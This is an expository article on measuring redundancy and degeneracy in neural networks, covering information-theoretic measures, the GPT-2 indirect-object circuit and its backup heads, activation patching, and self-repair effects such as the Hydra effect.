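# Measuring functional degeneracy and redundancy inside neural networks

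## What redundancy and degeneracy mean in a neural network

Redundancy and degeneracy both mean that a system has more than one way to produce the same result. In strict redundancy, interchangeable parts do the same job. Degeneracy involves different parts that can do the same job but also have their own effects, so they behave differently under some conditions. The terms come from engineering and biology. They matter for neural networks because researchers usually find out what a component does by removing it and measuring what changes. If another component can do the same job, the output stays the same, and the removed component appears to have had no function even if the network was using it.

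A component is any part of a network that a researcher can intervene on, such as a neuron, an attention head or a layer. A pathway is a set of components, and the connections between them, that still produces a behavior after the researcher disables the alternatives.

### Copies and alternatives

*Measures of degeneracy and redundancy in biological networks* (Tononi, Sporns and Edelman, 1999) defines degeneracy as the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function, reserves the term "redundancy" for identical elements that do so, and gives formulas for both. *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems* (Edelman and Gally, 2001) argues that degeneracy occurs at every level of biology, from genes to populations.

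*Network, degeneracy and bow tie*, a paper on the immune system, illustrates redundancy with a twin-engine boat and degeneracy with a boat that has sails and oars. Bad fuel would stop both engines, but the second boat can still be rowed when there is no wind. *Degeneracy* (Whitacre, 2010) gives an example from the cell. Glucose can pass through either of two chains of reactions, glycolysis and the pentose phosphate pathway, and each can replace the other if necessary, although their total effects on the cell differ.

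Researchers use the two terms loosely. *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks* lists "functional redundancy" and "distributed robustness" among other names for degeneracy, so a result reported as redundancy may be either redundancy or degeneracy.

Synergy is an effect that appears only when several components act together. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) applies a method from information theory that separates synergy from redundancy to language models. Partial information decomposition splits the information that two variables carry about a third into four parts: what only the first provides, what only the second provides, what either one provides by itself (redundant information), and what only the pair provides together (synergistic information). For example, if a lamp lights only when two independently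 tossed fair coins disagree, seeing one coin leaves even odds that the lamp is lit, but seeing both tells you whether it is, so all the information is synergistic. If the lamp instead lights only when the first coin shows heads, and the second coin is glued to the first so that they always match, seeing either coin tells you whether the lamp is lit, so all the information is redundant.

Redundancy is harder to tell from degeneracy in a trained network than with engines and oars. Training starts from random numbers and adjusts every weight separately, so in practice no two attention heads end up with the same weights. If redundancy requires identical structure, it hardly ever occurs, and nearly every overlap in function counts as degeneracy. Paclet and Duprat (2026), in *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy*, face the same problem in the nervous system, where no two pools of motor neurons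 match. Following Tononi and colleagues, they compare elements by their effects on a chosen output rather than by their structure.

That comparison depends on the test conditions. Paclet and Duprat discuss an experiment by Powell and colleagues on a circuit in the crab's stomach that grinds food. Stimulating a particular neuron or applying a peptide can start the circuit's rhythm. The two methods recruit different neurons but produce comparable rhythms. A hormone then makes the two rhythms diverge, whereas input from a sensory nerve affects both similarly. An experimenter who had tested only the sensory nerve would have had no reason to doubt that the circuits were redundant. Likewise, in a neural network, a single condition under which two components diverge is enough to show that they are not copies, but agreement under every condition tested so far does not rule out divergence under the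 next.

The level of description also matters. Paclet and Duprat use the example of a neuron with four inputs, taken from a review by Albantakis and colleagues. If each input is strong enough to make the neuron fire alone, Albantakis and colleagues call the inputs redundant. If the inputs are weaker and unequal, so that only certain combinations make the neuron fire, they call those combinations degenerate. The four sending neurons are the same in both cases, and only the strength of their connections differs. The classification therefore depends on whether a researcher counts connections as part of the component, and researchers who study attention heads have to make the same choice.

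### Heads, the residual stream and ablation

Most of the experiments use a transformer, the standard design for language models. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token position, it keeps a running list of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer contains several attention heads and a small feed-forward network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and each of these reads the residual stream and adds its result to it. An MLP works on one position at a time, while an attention head moves information between positions. The head compares a query, computed at the current position, with a key at that position and each earlier one. These comparisons determine how much weight each position's value gets in the head's result. A head "attends" to the positions that get the most weight. After the last layer, the model turns the residual stream into logits,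 one score for each token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability that the token comes next.

Ablation removes a component's contribution from this sum. The researcher sets the contribution to zero, to its average over many inputs, or to its value on another input, then runs the rest of the network. Attention, MLPs and the normalization steps between them are nonlinear, which lets one component cover for another or depend on it. The loss from removing two components together can therefore differ from the sum of the losses from removing each alone, whereas the two would always be equal if later stages only added.

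### A circuit with two components

The smallest circuit that shows these possibilities has two components, A and B, that feed one output, which is 1 when both are active. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a slightly more complex version of this circuit and sorts a network's connections into three types named after logic gates. In the OR case either component alone is enough to produce a 1, in the AND case the output needs both, and in the ADDER case each component supplies half.

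| Case | Both active | A removed | B removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ADDER | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

Removing A alone, or B alone, causes a drop of 0 in the OR case, 1 in the AND case and 1/2 in the ADDER case. Removing both causes a drop of 1 in all three cases, but a researcher who removes one component at a time would call A useless, indispensable and half responsible, respectively.

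Chen and colleagues built all three as a one-layer transformer with two attention heads. In the OR and AND versions each head always writes the number 1, and the only difference is the function that receives their sum *x*. For AND it is ReLU(*x* − 1), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so a sum of 2 gives 1 and a sum of 1 gives nothing. For OR it is 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*), which reaches 1 as soon as one head is active and then stays there. The heads themselves do not change between the two versions. Whether a head is dispensable depends on what happens downstream of it. (In their ADDER version the heads write 1 and 1.5; equal halves make the comparison simpler.)

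The AND row is the clearest case of synergy, and the ADDER row has none. The OR row has two pathways, but it does not show whether B was active in the intact circuit or became active only after A was removed. It also does not show whether A and B are copies or different mechanisms. Suppose A detects a repeated word by matching the word itself, while B relies on the word that followed it the first time. On text with both clues, the row is 1, 1, 1, 0. On text with only A's clue, B contributes nothing and the row becomes 1, 0, 1, 0. Two copies could not produce this second row, because removing either one would always have the same effect.

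Redundancy can also mean statistical overlap between components. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) records the activity of attention heads in several language models, including Google's Gemma 3 4B, and ranks the heads from most synergistic to most redundant according to the information that pairs of them share over time. Two heads can share a lot of information in this sense even if neither can replace the other, because the measure doesn't involve removing a head or examining a particular output.

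### The indirect object task in GPT-2 small

The standard natural example is a circuit in GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. The model has 124 million parameters and 12 layers of 12 attention heads, or 144 heads in total. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how it completes a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object, and the rule is to pick the name that appears only once. The task is called indirect object identification (IOI).

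Wang and colleagues scored the model by the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated one. Over 100,000 sentences built from templates, the difference averaged 3.56, and the model gave the correct name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the repeated one.

They traced the behavior to 26 heads in seven classes.

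| Class | Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | At "went", record that the word before was "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first "John" and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", attend to "went", using the record that the previous-token heads left there, and signal the repetition |
| S-inhibition | 4 | At the final "to", attend to the second "John" and steer the name movers away from that name (S is the subject) |
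| Name mover | 3 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over the copying of "Mary" when the name movers are gone |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |

The middle of this table shows two different mechanisms for the same job. Duplicate-token heads find the earlier "John" directly, while induction heads find it through the word that followed it, using the output of the previous-token heads. Both pass the position of the first "John" to the S-inhibition heads. The two groups resemble the two word-detectors in the toy example, but the description alone does not show whether either group would be enough without the other.

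One step later, Wang and colleagues measured how two kinds of information combine. The S-inhibition heads carry one signal about which name occurred twice and another about where it first appeared. The researchers reversed one signal at a time by feeding these heads activations from altered sentences. Reversing the position signal lowered the logit difference to −0.99, so the model favoured "John". Reversing the name signal lowered it only to 1.77. The sum of 2.31 times the position signal and 0.99 times the name signal fits the results well, with each signal counted as +1 when intact and −1 when reversed. This is close to the ADDER case with unequal shares. The two mechanisms serve the same function here, but neither is a backup for the other, since losing either one immediately changes the output.

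Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers, which are at the end of the circuit, when they removed all three name movers together and the model still did the task. Of the eight backup heads, four behave much like ordinary name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one attends more to the first "John", and one attends to the second "John" and lowers that name's logit. The count of eight depends partly on how the researchers selected the heads. They kept those that belonged to no other class and had an effect above 2%, a threshold they call arbitrary.

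The four heads that resemble name movers may not be copies of them. Wang and colleagues doubt that training would select perfectly redundant modules, but they think redundancy is more likely when one looks only at a narrow slice of the training text. Heads that are interchangeable on IOI sentences may do different things in a recipe or a piece of code. Chen and colleagues sorted the connections of the IOI circuit into their three types and found that the OR connections into a given component came almost exclusively from heads of the same class, such as several induction heads that feed one S-inhibition head. They concluded that such heads are likely interchangeable. However, the class labels describe what heads do on this task, so a shared label is weak evidence that the heads duplicate each other on other text.

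GPT-2 small is tiny and old by 2026 standards, but researchers still use it because its backups have already been documented by hand. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding circuits, checks its algorithms on IOI and describes it as the most-replicated task in the field. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) runs the task on the original model and on five versions trained from different random starting points. Testing a new method for finding hidden alternatives requires a network where the answer is known. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) chose this one for *Conditional Co-Ablation* because other researchers had identified both the main heads and their backups. The paper also proves that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component if each component is measured only in the intact model.

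Even here the known answer is disputed. Gong and colleagues treat the backups as dormant heads that activate when the name movers are removed. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) think the compensating parts already oppose the main signal in the intact model, in proportion to its strength, and that removing the signal removes this opposition. Their intervention could reach ten heads in the IOI circuit. Seven followed this proportional rule, and all seven opposed the signal. The disagreement affects the count of pathways, because a head that finds "Mary" by itself is an alternative route to the answer, while a head that only stops opposing the answer raises the logit difference without providing another route.

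A tool for measuring degeneracy and redundancy therefore has to show, for any behavior, how many pathways can produce it and whether they are copies of one another or different mechanisms.

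## The Tononi–Sporns–Edelman measures of degeneracy and redundancy

Tononi and colleagues (1999) use information theory to distinguish copies of one mechanism from different mechanisms. They add random noise to a group of units in a system, measure how much of that noise the output reflects, and compare the results for groups of different sizes. If single units carry most of the information the whole system carries, their contributions overlap. How the information grows with group size is supposed to show whether the contributions overlap completely, as those of copies do, or only partly.

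### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy is a measure of uncertainty. For a variable X that takes each value x with probability p(x), it is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

and its unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of zero. Varley (2024), in *Generalized decomposition of multivariate information*, explains information as a drop in uncertainty, with a die as the example. A fair die has six equally likely values and an entropy of log₂ 6, about 2.58 bits. Someone who learns that the number is even can rule out three of the values, which leaves log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits. Learning that it was even was therefore worth 1 bit.

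Mutual information applies the same idea to two variables. It is the average drop in uncertainty about O that comes from learning X:

MI(X;O) = H(O) − H(O|X) = H(X) + H(O) − H(X,O)

Here H(O|X) is the uncertainty about O that remains once X is known, and H(X,O) is the joint entropy of X and O. The mutual information is zero if X and O are independent, and equals H(O) if X completely determines O.

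Mutual information has no direction, since MI(X;O) always equals MI(O;X). Paclet and Duprat list three situations in which the same value can arise: the units drive the output, the output feeds back on the units, or something else drives both. Feedback from the output can't happen within one pass through a transformer, because later layers do not write to earlier ones. But the prompt is always a common cause. In the IOI task, it determines both what a head computes and which name gets the higher logit, so a head that no later layer uses could still share information with the answer.

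This is why the method injects noise. It assumes that the system starts out still, so that its units and output share no information. The researcher then makes some units vary at random. Nothing else in the system influences this noise, so any information the output contains about it must have come from those units.

### From noise to two numbers

Suppose the system X has n units and the researcher has chosen an output O, which Tononi and colleagues call the output sheet. The computation has four steps.

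1. Choose k of the n units and inject noise of a fixed variance into each. The noise has to be uncorrelated, so that its value in one unit gives no hint of its value in another. The other units get none.
2. Compute the mutual information between these k units and the output, written MIᴾ(Xᵏ;O), where P stands for perturbation.
3. Repeat this for every possible group of k units and take the average, written ⟨MIᴾ(Xᵏ;O)⟩.
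4. Do the same for every k from 1 to n.

Redundancy compares the single units with the whole:

R = Σⱼ MIᴾ(Xⱼ;O) − MIᴾ(X;O)

The sum runs over the n single units. If each unit contributes something separate, the contributions add up to the total and R is zero. If all the units contribute the same thing, the sum includes it n times and R is large.

Degeneracy uses the whole curve:

D = Σₖ [⟨MIᴾ(Xᵏ;O)⟩ − (k/n) MIᴾ(X;O)]

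The subtracted term is a straight line that shows how much information a group of k units would have if information grew in proportion to group size. D adds up how far the real curve lies above that line.

Another way to write D is easier to picture. Every group of k units leaves behind a group of n − k, and pairing the two turns D into half the sum, over all k, of the average of

MIᴾ(group;O) + MIᴾ(rest;O) − MIᴾ(X;O)

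If the system is cut in two, adding the information on each side and subtracting the total gives the information both sides have in common. D is high if most cuts leave a lot of the same information on both sides. *Systematic Measures of Biological Networks, Part II* (2016) uses this form to extend the measure to networks modeled by differential equations, and averages it over all the ways of dividing the system.

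### Eight units, three curves

As an example, suppose that any k units of an idealized system carry min(k,h) bits about the output. Each unit adds one bit until the group has h bits, after which more units add nothing.

Each single unit then carries 1 bit and the whole system carries h, so R = n − h. Working out the sum for degeneracy gives D = h(n − h)/2. For eight units:

| System | h | R | D |
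|---|---|---|---|
| Independent units | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Partial overlap | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Copies | 1 | 7 | 3.5 |

In the middle row, the curve runs 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, while the straight line rises in steps of 0.5 from 0.5 to 4. The gaps between them are 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0, which add up to 8. Any four units contain all the information, so when the units are split into two groups of four, each group contains all of it.

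These curves are stipulated rather than measured. A linear network can approximate them if its units write to h separate output channels and the background noise is weak, because any group of units can then move the output in at most h independent directions.

The eight exact copies score above zero, although Paclet and Duprat write that the two terms of the formula cancel entirely in a fully redundant system. The terms they mean are the overlap expected in a group of k if overlap grew in proportion to group size, and the group's actual overlap. For the copies, the expected overlap is 7k/8 and the actual overlap is k − 1. The difference is 1 − k/8, which reaches zero only for the full set. Small groups always have less overlap than expected because a single unit cannot overlap with itself.

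Copies have a low D because together they provide only one bit, which limits what the two sides of a cut can share, and not because D penalizes units for being alike. Dividing D by the total information, h, gives (n − h)/2, which is 3.5 for the copies and 2 for the partial overlap, so the copies have the higher D per bit. The formula for D also gives the same value when h and n − h are swapped, so eight nearly independent units with h = 7 have a D of 3.5, just as the copies do. Only R distinguishes these two systems, since it is 1 for the nearly independent units and 7 for the copies. The contrast that Tononi and colleagues wanted becomes sharper with more units. Among 100 units, copies have a D of 49.5 and the half-overlapping system has a D of 1,250.

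### The original simulations

Tononi and colleagues tested the measures on simulated neural systems with different connections. Degeneracy was low when each element affected the output independently. It was also low when many elements affected the output in the same way and had no independent effects. Paclet and Duprat identify this second case as a fully interconnected network. Degeneracy was high when many different elements could affect the output in a similar way but also had independent effects. These results match the three rows of the table.

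The researchers then selected networks for high degeneracy and found that these also had high complexity. Complexity here means the average mutual information between one part of a system and the rest, without reference to any output. Whitacre finds the two concepts similar because degenerate components are both redundant and independent, and complex systems are both integrated and specialized.

Part of this correlation follows from the mathematics. Li and Li (2019), in *Entropy, mutual information, and systematic measures of structured spiking neural networks*, proved that a network with high degeneracy must also be complex. This is plausible because, when all the quantities are computed from one joint distribution, two halves of a system can't share more information about an output than they share with each other. The simulations are therefore weaker evidence about how brains evolved than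 the correlation might suggest.

They also made the calculation easier by using a linear model whose activity was Gaussian (bell-curve) and whose statistics did not change over time. In such a system, the covariance matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of units varies together, determines every entropy, so a formula can replace sampling. A trained transformer is neither linear nor Gaussian, so its covariance matrix alone does not determine its entropies.

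### The toy circuit

The two-component circuit shows what happens without linearity. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, and let noise set a component's value by a fair coin toss. The method applies noise to A while holding B fixed, which requires choosing a value for B.

In the OR case, suppose each component rests at 1 while the other gets noise. The output is then always 1, so A and B each carry 0 bits about it. When both components get noise, the output is 0 a quarter of the time and has an entropy of 0.81 bits, so R is 0 + 0 − 0.81 = −0.81 bits. If the components rest at 0 instead, the output equals whichever component gets noise, so A and B each carry 1 bit and R is 1 + 1 − 0.81 = 1.19 bits.

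The table gives R for all three cases and for the lamp that lights only when two coins disagree. In the last column, both components vary throughout.

| Case | Other component stays at 1 | Other component stays at 0 | Both always vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | −0.81 | 1.19 | −0.19 |
| AND | 1.19 | −0.81 | −0.19 |
| ADDER | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Lamp | 1 | 1 | −1 |

When both components are active, as they are in the intact circuit, the OR circuit has negative redundancy and the AND circuit has positive redundancy. This is the reverse of what one would expect from ablation, since either component can stand in for the other in the OR circuit but not in the AND circuit. The lamp is purely synergistic when both coins vary, but it gets the same score as a pair of copies when one coin is held fixed, because the other coin alone then determines the lamp's state.

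The ADDER is the only true sum here, and its score does not depend on the other component's resting state. It scores 0.5 because an output of one half doesn't show which component was on. If the components write 1 and 1.5, as in Chen and colleagues' version, all four sums differ and R is zero in every column.

With only two units, D always equals R/2, so it adds no information beyond R. D can distinguish one kind of overlap from another only with three or more units.

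The table also shows that D is high when many small groups of units can each strongly change the output. If disturbing a small group changes nothing, the group has no information about the output and lowers D. This is the reverse of a common description of the measure, found in *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks*, in which a system is highly degenerate if disturbing a group of units leaves its output unchanged. The 1999 measures therefore quantify shared influence, which is not the same as being able to replace a lost component, and the OR circuit has one without the other.

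### Redundancy minus synergy

Paclet and Duprat credit a 2015 paper by Barrett with the general explanation for the negative values. Calculating R involves subtracting the information of the whole system, which includes synergy, the information that appears only when several units are considered together. R is therefore redundancy minus synergy, and an R of zero can mean either that there is no overlap or that overlap and synergy are equal.

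The cancellation can be complete, as with the two lamps from the previous section. Two coins, glued together, control a red lamp that lights on heads. Two separate coins control a green lamp that lights when they disagree. The output is the state of both lamps, and all the coins vary at once. Each glued coin carries 1 bit about the output, and each separate coin carries no information by itself. The single contributions add up to 2 bits, and the four coins together also carry 2 bits, so R is zero.

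D is also zero, because the average information rises linearly with the number of coins, from half a bit for one coin to 1 bit for two, 1.5 for three and 2 for four. Both measures give the same result as they would for independent units, although one bit is available from either of two coins and the other requires two coins together. Separating redundancy from synergy requires a method that estimates each individually, such as partial information decomposition.

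### Boolean networks and the frozen units

Kocaoglu and Alexander tested whether the measure works outside the weighted networks for which Tononi and colleagues designed it. They simulated Boolean networks of ten nodes, a simplified model of genes that switch one another on and off. Each node is 0 or 1 and takes its next value from one or two other nodes by a randomly chosen rule, such as AND, OR or COPY. Five random nodes served as the output. To inject noise, the researchers flipped the chosen nodes with a probability of 0.25. Each simulation ran for 1,000 time steps.

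Then they cut connections, starting with those of one node and continuing until none were left. In one version they cut only the incoming connections of the chosen nodes, and in another they cut the outgoing ones as well. Degeneracy rose in both versions. It should have fallen, because no node can perform another's function in a network without connections.

Kocaoglu and Alexander suspected that isolated nodes were distorting the measure, because a node with no input keeps the same value forever, and a very robust mechanism would also produce a constant value. To test this, they gave every node a small chance of flipping (0.05), whether or not it belonged to the perturbed group. Degeneracy now fell as they cut more connections, and it was lowest when none remained. They concluded that the measure works for these networks only if every node's activity changes over time.

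That condition would be hard to meet in a trained network, because many artificial neurons output zero unless their input exceeds a threshold, and on a narrow task some may stay at zero for every test sentence. The correction also has a drawback. Random flips everywhere add a second source of noise, and in the toy circuit letting the other component vary was enough to change the sign of R.

Another limit of the study is that it did not compute D for any single network. The researchers perturbed one group of nodes in each random network, instead of trying every group, and averaged over 1,000 networks, a shortcut they call partial degeneracy. The results therefore describe a population of random networks.

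Individual values were sometimes negative, although the averages stayed above zero. Kocaoglu and Alexander consider the biological meaning of a negative value unclear. Synergy is a likely explanation. If much of the information appears only when many nodes vary together, small groups have less than their proportional share and the curve falls below the line. This is why D is −0.41 in the OR circuit with both components active.

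Partial degeneracy peaked when about five of the ten nodes received noise. Kocaoglu and Alexander think that perturbing half the nodes gives the best chance of disrupting one of two alternative structures but not the other. The size of the output may also contribute, because five binary nodes can carry at most 5 bits, and in the idealized curves the gap is widest where the group first has all the information the output can hold.

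Other researchers have computed the measures in networks of Hodgkin–Huxley neurons, a detailed mathematical model of how nerve cells fire. When connections were weak, redundancy and degeneracy both rose with complexity. When connections were stronger, redundancy fell as complexity rose, while degeneracy hardly changed. So the two measures can behave differently in a nonlinear system. Kocaoglu and Alexander report that this work also produced negative degeneracy values when connections were weak or sparse.

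### Larger networks

Ten binary nodes have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible states. Kocaoglu and Alexander also tried 100 nodes and found that the estimated entropy stopped rising once more than about 20 of them received noise, because the simulation was too short. Entropy estimated from a sample of 1,000 states can't exceed log₂ 1,000, about 10 bits, even if the system's true entropy is higher. A hundred binary nodes have 2¹⁰⁰ states, roughly 10³⁰, and a simulation would need at least that many steps to visit them all. The researchers call the calculation infeasible even for networks of moderate size.

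Li and Li's largest models represent two layers of visual cortex, each with 16 patches of 400 simulated neurons, or 12,800 neurons in all. Recording exactly when each neuron fires would produce far more possible patterns than any simulation could sample, so they divided time into short windows, counted the spikes of each local population in each window, and sorted the counts into a few ranges. They proved that the resulting entropy is well defined and that estimates from simulations converge on it as the simulations get longer.

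Treating each population of neurons as one unit makes the calculation possible, but if two neurons in the same population are copies, the measure no longer captures their overlap. Paclet and Duprat propose something similar for a model of the spinal cord, grouping about fifty parameters into a handful of blocks, one for each pathway. They acknowledge that the result then omits overlap and synergy inside a block, and that moving the boundaries changes D even when the circuit stays the same. They would compare several groupings and treat the differences as findings. In GPT-2 small, using the seven classes of heads as blocks could show whether duplicate-token heads and induction heads overlap, but not whether the three name movers overlap with one another.

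### Trained networks

Few studies apply the 1999 measures to trained artificial networks. *Integrated Information Increases with Fitness in the Evolution of Animats* applies a closely related measure to the networks of evolved artificial agents. This measure is the information the whole network carries from one time step to the next, minus what the individual nodes carry. Reversing its sign gives the same form as R, with the network's next state as the output. The synergy ranking of attention heads mentioned in the previous section does not inject noise.

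Applying the original procedure to the IOI circuit would mean treating its 26 heads as the units. These form 2²⁶ groups, about 67 million, and all 144 heads of the model form about 2 × 10⁴³. Not every group has to be measured, because D needs only the average for each group size, which can be estimated from a random sample of groups.

Estimating the mutual information is harder. Each head in GPT-2 small computes 64 numbers at every token position, so ten heads compute 640. The Gaussian formula is easy to apply but wrong for a nonlinear network. Estimators that make no assumption about the distribution usually compare each sample with its nearest neighbors, and the number of samples they need grows quickly with the number of dimensions.

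Paclet and Duprat point to a further difficulty with deterministic systems. If nothing outside the perturbed group varies, the group determines the output exactly. For continuous variables, the mutual information then has no upper limit, and the estimate keeps rising with more samples. A language model's logits are deterministic in this way once the prompt is fixed. Paclet and Duprat's remedy is to add weaker noise to the other units, but the result then depends on the ratio between the two noise levels.

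The effect of the injected noise's variance on R is easy to calculate for a sum of two equal components with Gaussian background noise. If s is the variance of the injected noise divided by that of the background, one component carries ½ log₂(1 + s) bits about the sum, and both together carry ½ log₂(1 + 2s). With s = 0.01, each component carries almost exactly half of the total, and R is practically zero. With s = 100, each carries 3.33 bits, both together carry 3.83, and R is 2.83. The circuit is the same in both cases, but stronger noise makes components that appeared independent look like near copies.

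This is a problem for the logit difference, which is also a single number. With strong enough noise, any two heads that affect it appreciably would look redundant, because either can move that number over most of its range. If the output were several numbers, such as the logits of many names, heads could differ in how they affect it.

A researcher studying an artificial network still has to decide what to read from its output units, although Paclet and Duprat say that the choice of output is hardly a problem there because those units are known. In their own example from motor control, a simulated arm can still move smoothly without feedback from its tendons, but it loses a three-burst pattern of muscle activity that accompanies fast movements. The tendon signal therefore looks dispensable if the output is the movement, but is essential if the output is the muscle pattern.

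They propose to compute D twice, once for muscle activity and once for movement, and expect the second value to be higher because several muscle patterns can produce the same movement. They argue that a lower value could only be an error, but the idealized curves suggest it could be correct. A coarser output means a smaller h. For eight units, reducing h from 8 to 4 raises D from 0 to 8, but reducing it further to 1 lowers D to 3.5. Replacing the full set of logits with one logit difference could therefore raise or lower D.

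A name mover normally writes something that corresponds to a name. Adding random numbers that correspond to nothing in particular gives later layers input they never learned to handle, so their response may be a poor guide to how they treat real text. Weak noise avoids this but tests only small changes around one prompt, where the network behaves almost linearly. Paclet and Duprat recommend noise that is wide enough to be informative but narrow enough that the system keeps producing the same kind of behavior. They regard D as a local value that can differ between starting points, which in a language model would mean a separate D for each prompt. Replacing each head's output with its output on a different, randomly chosen sentence would keep the individual values realistic, though no sentence would produce the combination.

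Gong and colleagues describe the difficulty of telling a dormant backup head from an irrelevant one. The procedure would have this difficulty even with realistic noise, because it never removes the name movers. Noise added to a head's output enters the residual stream whether or not the head was doing anything, so the two heads could score the same if their outputs reach the logits with similar strength.

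## Removing or replacing one component at a time

Removing a component tests it more directly than adding noise does. Testing all 144 heads of GPT-2 small is easy because each test takes only one extra run of the network, but interpreting the results is harder.

### Ablation and activation patching

A single-component ablation needs a prompt, a component and a score such as the logit difference. The researcher runs the model once intact and once with the component's output overwritten, then subtracts one score from the other. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the component's average a slightly better replacement than zero, since zero has no special meaning inside a network. They generally recommend activation patching instead, which takes the replacement from a second prompt that the researcher has chosen for comparison. To find out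 how a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", the steps are:

1. Choose a similar prompt with a different answer, such as "The Louvre is in".
2. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations.
3. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved one.
4. Measure how far the logits move from "Rome" toward "Paris".
5. Repeat for every other component.

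Both prompts are in English and ask for a location, so the patch leaves that information unchanged and changes only what depends on the landmark. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would locate the components that track the language. Ablation can't separate these kinds of information, because it removes everything the component contributes. But patching gives a component a score of zero if its activation is the same on both prompts, even if the model could not answer without it.

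### Noising and denoising

The clean prompt produces the behavior, and the corrupted prompt is used for comparison. Noising replaces a component's activation in the clean run with its activation from the corrupted run, to test whether the component is necessary for the behavior. Denoising does the reverse, to test whether the component is sufficient to restore the behavior.

The two tests can give opposite results. In the toy circuit, suppose A and B are both active on the clean prompt and both inactive on the corrupted one. Patching A then changes the output by these amounts:

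| Case | Noising A | Denoising A |
|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 1 |
| AND | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Denoising detects A in the OR case, where noising misses it. But denoising would give the same result if A were the only component in the circuit, so a high denoising score shows that A has an alternative only when the noising score is much lower.

Denoising is also more likely to identify components near the end of a circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words. With random words as the corrupted prompt, noising either component breaks the behavior. Denoising the neuron restores it, because the neuron's clean activation already reflects the head's output. Denoising the head alone does not, because the word "Peace" is still missing.

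### Two readings of a small effect

If ablating a component barely changes the output, the component may be irrelevant, or something else may have compensated for its loss. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, distinguish these cases by also measuring the component's direct effect. The step that turns the residual stream into logits is linear apart from normalization, so a researcher who holds the normalization fixed can calculate how much an attention head's output adds to the logit of the correct token, ignoring anything later layers do with that output.

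If nothing later responded to the ablation, the logit would change by exactly as much as the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda define self-repair as the difference:

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit, and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the network makes up for 60% of the loss.

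This formula works only for heads that contribute directly to the answer. An induction head in the IOI circuit acts through the S-inhibition heads and has almost no direct effect, so the formula would not detect any compensation for its loss.

### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared the two measurements in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a player is known for. For each prompt, they ablated one layer at a time by replacing its output with its outputs on 15 other prompts, and tracked the logit of the model's preferred answer.

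At most layers, ablation did less damage than the direct effect implied. McGrath and colleagues had expected at least as much, because ablation can also disrupt later layers. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. It was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit.

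Some of this compensation came from late MLPs that lowered the logit of the preferred answer in the intact model, an effect McGrath and colleagues call erasure. These MLPs lowered the logit less when an attention layer that promoted the answer was removed. Compensation was most regular at layer 23 of 32, where a straight line relating it to direct effect explained 92% of the variance. Almost all of the compensation at that layer was reduced erasure rather than a second pathway taking over.

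Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads result from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation, because their model was trained without dropout. They conjectured that training sometimes breaks components by accident, which would favor networks that still work when a component fails.

### Three sources of self-repair

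Rushing and Nanda looked for the same effect on ordinary text by ablating each head of Pythia-1B, an open model, one at a time on a million tokens of its training data. They repeated the test on other model families. For many heads in later layers, the model partly compensated for the ablation. The amount of compensation varied so much from token to token that they doubted any single mechanism or simple rule could explain it. Sometimes the compensation exceeded the loss, and the correct token's logit rose.

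One source is LayerNorm, the normalization step that divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes the stream shorter. The model then divides by a smaller number, which amplifies everything that remains. If S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it, then with no other response

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

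If the original logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5, and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, removing the head changes the logit by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5. The 2% change in scale offsets more than a third of the loss, even though no other component has changed its output.

For one head of the smaller Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it had the largest direct effect, the ratio was above 1 in 91% of cases when the replacement came from other text, 99% when it was the average, and 100% when it was zero. Rushing and Nanda estimate LayerNorm's share at about 30%, but they describe this in one place as a share of the head's direct effect and in another as a share of the self-repair. They limited each token's percentage to between 0 and 100 before averaging, and they regard the result as a rough indication.

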